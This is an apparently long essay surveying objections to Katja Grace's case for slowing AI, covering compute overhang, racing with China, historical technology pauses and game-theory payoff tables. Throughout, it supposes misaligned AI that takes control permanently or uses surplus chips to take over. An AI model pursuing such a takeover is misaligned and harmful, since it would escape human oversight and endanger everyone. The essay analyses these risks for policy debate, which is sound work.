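# Objections to Slowing AI Raised in Response to Katja Grace's Essay

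## What Grace argued and which objections the essay answered in advance

Proposals to slow AI aim to make it less dangerous by holding back parts of its development. Their proponents worry that companies will build AI systems far more able than humans, that nobody will know how to give those systems acceptable goals, and that the systems will then kill everyone or take control permanently. For years, most people with this worry worked on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Few tried to get companies to delay building the dangerous systems or not build them at all.

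In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts criticized the neglect of slowing AI as an option. The essay drew long comment threads on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites that host much of the debate among people worried about AI. It opens with a mock conversation in which some people resolve to build a perfectly good superhuman AI, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. Others ask whether somebody should try to stop the building of dangerous AI. The first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional enough to try it.

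Grace professes no strong view on whether anyone should carry out any particular plan to slow AI. Grace asks that the first guess about slowing AI be "a strong 'probably'", and that people think for a decent while before writing off the whole range of options. By the conclusion, the strong "probably" has softened into a tentative yes. Grace holds most firmly that slowing AI and alignment should be judged by the same standard. Both are hard, and people who respond to huge obstacles in alignment with huge efforts shouldn't treat obstacles as a reason to give up on slowing AI. A reader can accept all of this and still decide, after thinking it over, that slowing AI is a mistake.

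### Three kinds of slowing under one name

Grace uses "slowing down" for any of these:

- slower AI progress in general, as would happen if funding for AI fell;
- a shift of effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, as might happen if worry about very large models moved people and money to other projects;
- a halt to whole categories of work until people can be confident of their safety, as would happen if AI researchers agreed that certain systems posed catastrophic risks and declined to build them until that changed.

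Slowing AI might mean permanently halting work on a system that is dangerous by its nature. A pause, meaning a temporary halt to developing more capable AI, is therefore only one form of slowing, though many of the objections focus mainly on it. Grace's list of possible actions includes persuading researchers and funders to stop advancing AI, limiting the supply of computing power ("compute"), and delaying the publication of results. Leó Szilárd and other physicists arranged such delays in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

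Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought Grace's essay grouped too many different things under one name. Commenting on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), an EA Forum post linking to the essay, Brundage agreed with many of the particular points but thought the title didn't fit them. The comment distinguished between cutting investment in compute, moving people from capabilities research (work that increases what AI systems can do) to safety research (work meant to prevent harm, including alignment), showing restraint in deployment, and raising the alarm. Many of these things were already happening. Brundage would use the phrase only for a lower rate of improvement in the world's peak or average AI capabilities, whether or not anyone deploys them. Brundage agreed that little work on slowing AI existed in that sense, but thought many of Grace's arguments actually defended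 AI policy in general.

Another user, Seo Sanghyeon, questioned the part about deployment. Seo argued that companies that hold back their products attract less funding and so improve their systems more slowly, which means restraint in deployment should count as slowing even by Brundage's definition. Seo asked which step of this argument was wrong.

Brundage replied that the money and the progress came mostly from elsewhere. Compute had become cheaper through general advances in chips, video games, and everyday systems such as machine translation, and much less through sales of the most powerful models. Google got its value from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, through things like speech synthesis, and was said to treat the laboratory as a long-term investment. A company could also make a release safer without cancelling it, and the main obstacle to safety was a shortage of good ideas and of people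 to carry them out. Brundage added that nearly all of these points might change, and noted that datacenter sales made up a rising share of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue. This caveat matters a good deal because the more an AI company depends on income from its newest models, the stronger Seo's chain of reasoning becomes, and the harder it is to restrain deployment without also slowing capabilities.

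The complaint about the name also matters in practice, because an objection can count against one form of slowing but not another. For example, the concern that unused chips could pile up during a pause is a reason to worry about pausing, but not a reason to keep researchers out of safety work.

### The objections Grace had already heard

Grace had been arguing about slowing AI in person for months and had collected the replies. Three came from *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2022 under the headline "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one happy "fossil fuel community" that goes to the same parties. He said AI was similar, because people worried about safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams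 worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

Alexander therefore warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to the companies that respond to shame, and would give the lead in the race to developers who cared less. Alexander illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether it would be better to get superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. Alexander allowed that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the thirty extra years might bring such advances in alignment that even skeptics would pay attention. Coordination was a second difficulty, since American regulation doesn't bind China and an agreement with China "sounds really hard". Alexander also feared for the alliance with the companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and described turning on the companies as "defecting".

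Alexander gave ground on China, though. AI policy people who heard the challenge would ask whether a deal was harder than solving alignment, and Alexander answered, "Okay, fine, you win this one." Grace made the same point about standards four months later.

Grace argues against all three objections. To the claim that AI is a race, Grace responds with simple game-theory models in which building AI stops being the best move once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. To the charge of defecting, Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either. Grace also argues that coordination seldom needs a treaty. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because they know it does them no good, and custom keeps almost everyone from wearing Victorian clothes in the street. If advanced AI is likely to kill its makers, good information could be a large part of what keeps them from building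 it.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to the comparison with eating sand. The commenter argued that developers choose whether to build a system 1 percent better than the last one, which usually goes well, rather than whether to build the machine that kills everyone. Nobody knows which step is the deadly one, and even if ninety-nine developers think the next step is too dangerous, the hundredth can still take it. This objection seems right, because eating sand is bad from the first mouthful and so is a poor model for a technology that is beneficial at every step until the last.

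The other objections on Grace's list get very uneven treatment:

- *Slowing is futile, because everyone will die a few years later anyway.* Grace thinks a couple of years would be worth a lot. Safety research goes on meanwhile, relations between countries shift, and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020.
- *Nobody could convince enough people.* Grace points to a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and to easy conversations with Uber drivers. Persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies might be enough, Grace guesses, while admitting to having little evidence.
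- *Regulators don't understand advanced AI.* They don't need to, Grace answers, because ignorant regulation slows things down every day without meaning to.
- *Humanity would never build powerful AI, and would die on Earth when the sun swallows it.* Grace expects any delay to end by itself, and finds the worry too strange to argue with usefully.
- *Advanced AI would lower other risks to human survival.* This gets a footnote with a 2015 statement of the view by Nick Beckstead, and no rebuttal.

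Another LessWrong commenter noticed a drawback to the answer about regulators. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace insists that opposing one terrible technology is not Luddism, since a friend of progress should be choosy about technologies. Ignorant regulation may well slow AI, but it isn't choosy and can slow the useful and harmless kinds along with the dangerous one.

Grace left open several arguments that fast progress is good for safety. If developers build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, so that no one party gets far ahead and people know what they are dealing with. Safety research may work better on more advanced systems, in which case anyone who can bring about only a limited delay should save it for later. A push now may also use up money and hardware that would otherwise speed up progress near the end. Grace also left open two arguments for taking jobs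 in capabilities research, that the work is good training for safety research and that it means careful people will be present at critical moments. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of any of these arguments and thought they could "all go either way". Grace had particular doubts only about the value of having careful people present, since the feelings of the person who switches on an AI system hardly matter if it will pursue its own goals whatever its makers feel.

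The essay leaves the arguments for speed open, which is a big gap. Grace's case for thinking about slowing AI easily holds without an answer to them, but her tentative support for slowing it holds only if those arguments are weak or apply only to some kinds of slowing.

### Whether anyone can hold a technology back

Another version of the futility objection applies to technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a respectable earlier form of it, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, a government that cuts funding for a dangerous field only affects who develops the technology first.

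Grace replies in two steps. Nobody builds a machine that is worthless to its owner, and an AI that will probably destroy the world when somebody gives it a task belongs with the worthless machines. People might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would be pulling them towards it. Suppose, however, that the decision-makers do see a large profit. Then Grace has a list of technologies which, by Grace's guess, have substantial economic value and which people have nonetheless pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics:

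- The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Researchers working on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, and then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
- Many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, without any explicit agreement among them, although it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who tried gene editing.
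- Nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all met similar resistance.

AI Impacts estimates in *nuclear power* that one of these refusals, resistance to nuclear plants, loses some countries billions of dollars a year, perhaps tens of billions, and thousands of lives a year or more. Grace adds a case in which nobody was trying to slow progress. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. If economic forces were as strong as the objection requires, somebody would have tried sooner.

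The best reply on LessWrong took up the nuclear example. Countries held back nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons. If AI goes the same way, the commenter argued, the world will get military systems that plan against human adversaries and will miss many of the benefits. Another commenter brought up the Non-Proliferation Treaty, noting that people in the 1960s expected many states to get the bomb and only a few have done so since. The response was that five states had the bomb before the treaty, around four have acquired it since, and the treaty didn't prevent arsenals of thousands of warheads. That record has been good enough for nuclear weapons so far, but it wouldn't be for a technology that could end the world on its first use.

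In this exchange, the value of the nuclear example depends on what slowing AI is meant to achieve. The nuclear record is good evidence that restraint can gain decades, but poor evidence that it can bind every government that sees the technology as a potential weapon. Grace's list includes few cases of that kind. It does mention weapons, but with the remark that "maybe these just aren't useful".

Grace returned to the question in 2026, in a short post against the slogan that nobody can prevent progress. Grace complained that the slogan conflates more technology with a better world, so that anyone who wants less of a particular technology seems to oppose improvement. Grace also questioned the theory behind it, since funding, the cost of inputs and regulation plainly affect how fast a technology develops, and people who call slowing impossible seldom think speeding up is impossible too. Grace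 added that if they mean only that nobody can stop a technology completely, slowing it a lot would generally be enough.

One commenter on the 2026 post agreed that people can stop or delay some technologies but denied that AI is one of them. The commenter argued that AI combines three difficulties: its worst danger has little political weight, no scientific consensus behind it and no concrete disaster to point to; stopping it would bring massive economic costs; and it would have to stop quickly and worldwide. No technology on Grace's list has all three. Thalidomide, for example, gave drug regulators a disaster that anybody could understand.

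A reply in the same thread distinguished forgoing future gains from damaging the existing economy, and pointed out that nobody proposes to take away today's language models. There are many past examples of people forgoing gains from a technology, and of countries coordinating on restraint. The main remaining dispute is over the lack of consensus, but treating that as an objection comes close to saying that the case for concern cannot win because it hasn't won yet. The reply is persuasive as far as it goes. Human cloning is the most useful precedent, since many countries turned away from it before any catastrophe. But its backers gave up only a possible industry, whereas AI companies would be giving up the next product of an existing one.

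So the general claim that technology is unstoppable fails, and Grace needs no more than that for the thesis of 2022. It doesn't follow that slowing AI would do good. The most serious objections on that score came from these people:

- Rohin Shah, on LessWrong, in a comment that the user Sharmake quoted on the EA Forum under *Let’s think about slowing down AI*: slowing builds up an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or better methods that would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, and it is likely to fall hardest on safety-conscious developers, the companies that make a real effort to prevent catastrophe.
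- Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten: China or a less careful company would take the lead.
- Commenters on LessWrong: a year of delay is worth far more once researchers have advanced systems to study, and alignment research may get nowhere without them.
- A commenter on Grace's 2026 post: government red tape would slow safety research too, perhaps more than it slowed capabilities.
- Steven Byrnes, in a passage that Grace quotes: a push for regulation would fail, and would teach AI researchers to see safety researchers as enemies.

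## The objection that a pause would be followed by a sudden jump

Suppose every government banned progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Chipmakers would keep improving their chips during the ban, and researchers might keep finding more efficient ways to use them. When the ban ended, developers could train systems with far more computing power than anyone had used before. Capabilities would then climb very fast to near the level they would have reached without the ban. People would have months to get used to changes that would otherwise have taken years, and safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of systems. Anyone who expects a pause to end this way has a reason to oppose one and to hope that developers use computing power as it becomes available, so that progress stays smooth.

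Rohin Shah's version of the objection on LessWrong doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Shah argued that an overhang of chips and better algorithms would help a misaligned AI take over even if progress stayed smooth, and compared this to the saying that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point every eighteen months. Lifting a limit slowly could prevent a jump, but it would still leave extra chips for a misaligned AI to use. Slowing chip production would help with both problems.

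Paul Christiano, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, made a related claim in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Critics complained that it made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replied that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer, and that change would be more abrupt once they noticed. Slower scaling would have a similar effect, because companies would later scale up faster from a lower level of spending. Christiano thought it much better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because a company that already spends $10 billion has less room to multiply its spending suddenly. Christiano expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding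 RLHF, which still leaves some value in delay. Christiano defended RLHF for its value to alignment, not because speed was good in itself.

Three weeks later, the AI safety company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that removing an overhang requires capabilities progress, since drawing hidden abilities out of existing systems is a way of discovering new ones. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, few people knew of the trick outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became public, AI companies trained models to do it and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture is right that the delay was worth having, but the rise that followed is also a small case of what Christiano was worried about. The example therefore shows that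 an overhang can delay progress, but not how much of the delay remains after capabilities rise.

### How big the jump could be

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year pause, the same score would cost about 169 times less (13 × 13) at the end. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year, on a test of competition mathematics, to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Over two years, the cost would fall about 9-fold at the lowest of those rates and a million-fold at the highest.

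Even the middle figure overstates the jump, because the best system doesn't become 169 times more capable when an existing ability becomes 169 times cheaper to run. The figure is more relevant to Shah's version, since a misaligned AI could run many more copies of itself on the same hardware. Much of the fall in price also comes from new models that match an older model's score with less computing power, and a pause might stop anyone from training them. If a pause halved the pace of improvement, two years would bring one year's savings, and the same score would become 13 times cheaper instead of 169.

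There are good reasons to expect some such slowdown. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, points out that progress needs chips, algorithms, good tools for large training runs, and skilled people working in one place. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these. Chipmakers would invest less in research and factories, investors would put less money into AI, and fewer people would enter the field.

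One commenter thought the jump would be enormous anyway. In their example, Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, for a 64-fold gain. Better algorithms would supply another factor of 64 and growing budgets a factor of 8, making the largest affordable training run about 32,000 times bigger. This overstates the pace of chip improvement, because Nvidia released the two cards behind the fourfold figure two years apart. At that pace, chips would improve 8-fold in three years. If algorithms improved by the same amount and budgets still added a factor of 8, the total would be about 500. That would still be a very large jump, but it assumes that the pause slows nothing down.

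The post's author asked whether Nvidia really plans without considering what its largest customers will buy. Commenters answered that people would still want chips for video games and for running existing models. The video game argument is weaker now because most of Nvidia's sales go to datacenters. But the argument about existing models is much stronger than it was in 2023, so a ban on training alone might not reduce chip orders much.

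A pause now would also start from a much higher level of compute spending. In April 2023, the final training run of a leading language model cost around $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth about $1 trillion, so a developer who wanted far more computing power could have paid for it. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x* (2026) that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. These figures don't give AI's share of the world's computing power, but they strongly suggest that the stock of unused compute is smaller than in 2022, relative to what AI already uses. This somewhat weakens Christiano's concern about fast scaling from a low base. But a pause that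 began now and didn't limit chip production would build up a new stock faster than one in 2022 would have, because factories now make many more AI chips.

### How the design of a limit changes the jump

A cap on only the largest training runs is the easiest limit to imagine and the worst for overhang. One commenter on the August 2023 post thought it would leave 90 percent of the problem in place. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the relevant arithmetic in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). According to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At the 8-month rate, a training run at the old limit would after two years do what a run eight times larger did at the start. Capabilities would therefore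 keep rising under the cap, which would make the final jump smaller but also make the pause less effective at holding them back. Carlsmith suggests that the limits could tighten over time to allow for better algorithms. That would restrain capabilities more, but it would also make the jump larger if the limits suddenly went away.

A limit that also covers chip production directly addresses the hardware part of the overhang. A commenter who doubted the value of capping training runs favored this approach, arguing that a five-year delay to a chip factory takes longer to make up than a delay to software. Such a limit looks feasible, at least technically, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies such as ASML, which makes the machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Algorithms would still improve, though probably more slowly, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

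The third option is to lift the limit gradually. LessWrong users discussed a cap on computing power that doubled every 18 months while the available computing power doubled every two years. The gap between the two would halve every six years, so a tenfold gap would take about twenty years to close. A gradual release therefore has to be very slow or raise the cap much faster than available computing power grows. It also requires governments to keep to the schedule.

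Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes. Carlsmith would prefer restraints that apply again at each new level of capability, with developers allowed to take the next step once they meet a safety standard. Such a system doesn't remove the limit all at once, so a sudden jump would come only if the system collapsed. Carlsmith still lists overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire, and collapse is a real possibility for an agreement among rivals.

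### Whether other technologies caught up after a pause

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for historical cases and summarized the answer as "No." Heninger checked a database with 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. To count as an example, a technology had to grow steadily, pause for a reason outside the technology, and then grow rapidly back to the old trend because of better inputs. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

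The land speed record came closest to showing a sudden jump after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963, though engines kept improving in between. A jet-powered car then broke the record, and two years of extremely fast progress followed. That progress fell short of the old trend, and then there was another pause. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on land speed records. If the technology had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

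Optical cables look more like the predicted curve, with a pause and then a full recovery. But that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Prohibition in the United States was an actual ban that was later lifted, but Heninger found no usable figures on the cost of making alcohol before and after it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

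Heninger offers several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and the coalition that won the ban is still there when it comes up for renewal. Rules on recombinant DNA, for example, are still stricter than they were before the moratorium. A ban also scares away investors and students, and it reduces demand for the inputs that were supposed to keep improving. Advocates of nuclear power don't seem to expect overhang. They hope that lighter regulation would make new plants ten times cheaper, whereas extending the trend of the 1960s to the present would imply plants a million times cheaper.

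Not all commenters were convinced. One brought up the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving, and by the commenter's count the strength of the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found that naval tonnage data showed something like overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. A naval history blogger persuaded Heninger that the data weren't accurate even to within a factor of two. The blogger also noted that America built so many carriers because it was at war, which seems to me a sufficient explanation.

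A commenter on AI Impacts' site raised a different doubt that is harder to answer. For many technologies, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. If AI's bottleneck is compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause, those technologies are poor guides to AI. There are also far fewer relevant cases than several hundred graphs suggest, because hardly any technology has been paused from outside and then fully released. Heninger's study is good evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause, but it can't rule one out, and Heninger agrees that overhang remains plausible and worth considering.

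### When a jump would make the pause a mistake

People who raise overhang often conflate the claim that a pause would do harm overall with the claim that it would help less than it seems to. The August 2023 post separates them. A pause that helps less may still be well worth having. The post argues that a pause would do harm only if both most progress on alignment comes from studying systems close to superhuman level and the rebound is so fast that researchers end up with less useful time than if nobody had paused.

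The post grants the first for the sake of argument and disputes the second. Suppose that developers would normally take two years to move from the first really informative systems to the dangerous ones. If the rebound also takes two years, researchers lose none of that time and gain the years of the pause. They would lose much of the two years only if developers used up the whole overhang within months. That seems unlikely if developers still have to build datacenters, hire people and run experiments one after another. It is much more likely if the pause only caps training runs, because the datacenters and people would already be in place.

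A blunter reply appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that constant progress doesn't guarantee a gradual transition. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand faster AIs. And if training a system takes more hardware than running it, an overhang appears as soon as training ends, because the same chips can then run many copies. Racing ahead therefore doesn't remove the danger of a sudden jump. This is a strong argument against expecting smooth progress, though a pause that let chip production continue would add to the hardware available when the pause ended.

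The page also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct is a reason to distrust the argument when it comes from an AI company, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Bostrom's list and the reply to it

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts overhang in a long list of ways a pause could backfire:

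- It comes too early, looks pointless, and leaves people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Bad rules replace real safety work with box-ticking, or drive development underground, into the military or towards less careful developers.
- The economy slumps, and people fight harder over what is left.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Enforcement needs a powerful apparatus of control, which moves politics in a totalitarian direction.
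- Supporters of AI push back, attitudes polarize, and safety researchers lose influence.
- A brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban.
- The pause ends with an overhang and explosive advances, in a world that has had no chance to adapt to weaker systems.

The last two dangers can't both happen, because a ban that never ends can't release an overhang. If Heninger is right that temporary bans tend to last, that makes a permanent ban more likely and a sudden jump less likely.

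A critic on LessWrong replied that a pause that ends in an overhang has failed. A successful one, they said, would also stop progress in compute and algorithms and last until people agreed it was safe to continue. This reply is weak, because anyone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider how it might fail. The critic's better answer is that people are already adapting to weaker AI systems, which wouldn't disappear during a pause.

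Bostrom's main argument is that safe superintelligence might greatly extend people's lives, and some of the people now alive die during each year of delay. Considering only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most. Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations, and that Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death, 2.5 percent, is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Using that figure and a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, Carlsmith finds delay worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

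That calculation assumes a pause without side effects, so any risk added by an overhang must be subtracted from the benefit. If two years of safety research lower the risk by four points and the jump afterwards adds one, the net gain of three points still exceeds the 1.5 points lost to two years of ordinary deaths on Carlsmith's figures. If the jump added three points, the net gain would be only one point, and the pause would no longer benefit people alive today on balance, though it could still be worthwhile to anyone who gives future generations much weight.

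## The objection that China or less careful developers would gain

An overhang could cause trouble even if every developer stopped on the same day. If only some stop, the rest can use the time to catch up. One version of this worry is that the United States would slow down and China would take the lead. The other is that rules or public pressure would bind the companies that care about safety, while those that don't would carry on.

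People can raise the objection about China without thinking AI is safe. On LessWrong, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, described people who think AI is less likely to turn against humanity than the Chinese Communist Party is to set up a permanent dictatorship if democracies give up AI unilaterally. Shulman added that AI safety had caught on even less in China than in democracies, so a Chinese lead might also raise the risk of an accident.

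Rohin Shah gave an example of how less careful companies could gain. In his example, campaigners win public support, and the public demands limits on computing power for companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The limits then apply to companies that have AGI safety teams, but not to companies that scoff at the idea of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools.

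Careful drafting solves part of this problem, since a limit on computing power can apply to whoever uses it, whatever they call the product. But public shaming and voluntary promises only influence people who are willing to listen, and drafting can't change that. Scott Alexander had the same fear about shaming in 2022.

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in his 2023 list of considerations about slowing AI, also on LessWrong, that a safety-conscious developer can still cause a catastrophe, but is more likely than a less careful one to slow down near the end, put extra resources into making a critical model safe, and release it cautiously. Slowing only the leaders also leaves more companies close to the frontier, which may make it harder for them to agree. Some measures favor one country over another. American export controls on chips slow China, while domestic regulation slows the United States.

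Grace met this objection again in 2023, after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace granted that it might be better for one company to keep its lead and pause at the end than for everyone to pause for six months now. But Grace thought both options were pretty bad, and expected a short pause to make a long one more likely. The reply depends on that expectation. If a six-month pause made the careful companies lose their lead and led to nothing further, it would have the result Shah and Stein-Perlman warned about.

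### When building is the best move

Grace's main answer in 2022 was that AI may not be an arms race at all. The essay presents three simple games in which two players each choose whether to build or pass. Building costs 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other player has, worth 10. If doom follows, both players lose 10, and anyone who built has also spent the 1. The games differ only in *p*, the chance of doom if anyone builds. When only one player builds, the builder's payoff comes first in this table:

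| | No risk | 50% risk | Certain doom | Any risk *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One builds, one passes | 9, −10 | −1, −10 | −11, −10 | 9 − 20*p*, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −11, −11 | −1 − 10*p* each |

If there is no risk of doom, the situation is the classic arms race, a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. If doom is certain, nobody has a reason to build. If the risk is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other.

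Grace doesn't say where one kind of game turns into another, but the thresholds follow from the same numbers. If the other player passes, building pays 9 − 20*p* and passing pays 0, so building is better when *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building pays −1 − 10*p* and passing pays −10, so building is better when *p* is below 0.9. That gives three ranges:

- Below 0.45, building is always best.
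- From 0.45 to 0.9, the best move is to match the other player.
- Above 0.9, passing is always best.

In the middle range, each player has to guess what the other will do. At a 50 percent risk of doom, a player should build if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is building. That threshold rises to 50 percent at a 60 percent risk, and to 80 percent at a 75 percent risk. So two players who would both prefer that nobody built could still end up building out of fairly mild suspicion.

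In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace listed other factors that change the game. One is how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The table assumes it doesn't rise. If each builder instead added a separate risk *p* of doom, passing would always be best when *p* was above about 0.68, instead of 0.9. Another factor is whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. If losing to a rival whose AI worked as intended meant a loss of 5 instead of 10, the upper threshold would be 0.8. Neither change affects the lower threshold, below which a player builds even if the rival has stopped.

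Grace also made a spreadsheet to model a more complicated race, in which each player divides effort between safety and capabilities. In one case, full safety effort is the best choice in the model even though the conditions seem to favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus a 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is slightly more likely to waste a good outcome. Moving from no safety effort to full safety effort reduces a player's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero.

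It does so because half of each player's safety work is assumed to also help the rival. The careful player gives up any chance of winning but brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more. If none of the work carried over, full safety effort would only let an unsafe rival win.

Half seems generous for the rival in this example. Published safety research is free to read, but applying it takes time and computing power, and this rival spends nothing on safety. In the essay, Grace's friends also say that nobody knows whether the other side will use the research. The example shows that a low risk of doom isn't enough to justify racing, but it is much weaker evidence that a careful developer should stop competing with a reckless one.

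### How large the danger has to be

Under the payoffs in the table, AI is an ordinary arms race at the median risk estimate from Grace's survey of researchers, 5 to 10 percent. But Grace warned that the numbers were made up and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, replaces the made-up payoffs with a ratio. Let *W* be the gain from winning and *D* the loss from doom. If the rival passes, building is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). Grace's numbers fit the formula, since 9 / (9 + 11) is 0.45. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, both players would rather pause together than race, and neither has a reason to break an agreement it trusts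 the other to keep.

The post answered Hunter Ash, who argued on Twitter that a treaty couldn't work unless the chance of doom was well over 50 percent. Ash said that a country that learns its rival has secretly built a working superintelligence can't retaliate, because it has already lost. The 50 percent figure is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. But Ash is right that the fear of losing matters, because it affects how much trust an agreement needs.

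Suppose the risk of doom is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the post's model, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a player should build once the chance that the rival is building exceeds 56 percent. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 29 percent. The post says verification and assurance are the hard part.

Shulman's 2022 criticism of Grace raises both problems. Shulman thought that policymakers and AI researchers were more enthusiastic about the gains from AI than Grace's payoffs suggest, and more afraid of each other. Larger gains raise the threshold, and more fear makes an agreement harder to trust. Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

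Shulman argued that most AI companies spent almost nothing on preventing catastrophe, so they were unlikely to give up a highly profitable product for that purpose. He thought it would be much easier to get them to open their models to safety testing or pay for research that might demonstrate the danger. Good evidence of danger could then win support for stronger measures.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Shulman was too sure of what policymakers and voters wanted. He argued that opinion was shifting fast, so past behavior was a poor guide. His informal polls of Uber drivers and people on Twitter, admittedly a terrible sample, had found many people who wanted AI to slow down or were afraid of killer robots. Shulman replied that the public also worries about climate change and nuclear war, yet fossil fuels and nuclear arsenals remain.

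Better polls have since supported Habryka's view of the public. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. But these polls don't settle the dispute, because Shulman's main point was about people in power. Voters can worry for years before a government puts their concern ahead of growth or national security.

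The table also strengthens the earlier objection that a single optimistic developer can take the fatal step, because an optimist can push others into building too. Suppose one player puts the risk of doom at 30 percent and the other at 70 percent. The optimist builds whatever the other player does. Knowing this, the worried player expects −8 from building and −10 from passing, and so builds too. Good information could bring their estimates together, as Grace hopes, but it would have to persuade every developer capable of taking the fatal step. Otherwise, somebody needs the power to stop those who remain unpersuaded.

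### Racing without a good reason

One commenter found it very odd that Grace discussed arms races through payoff tables and ignored the obvious historical case, the race to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some American physicists had feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but the project went ahead.

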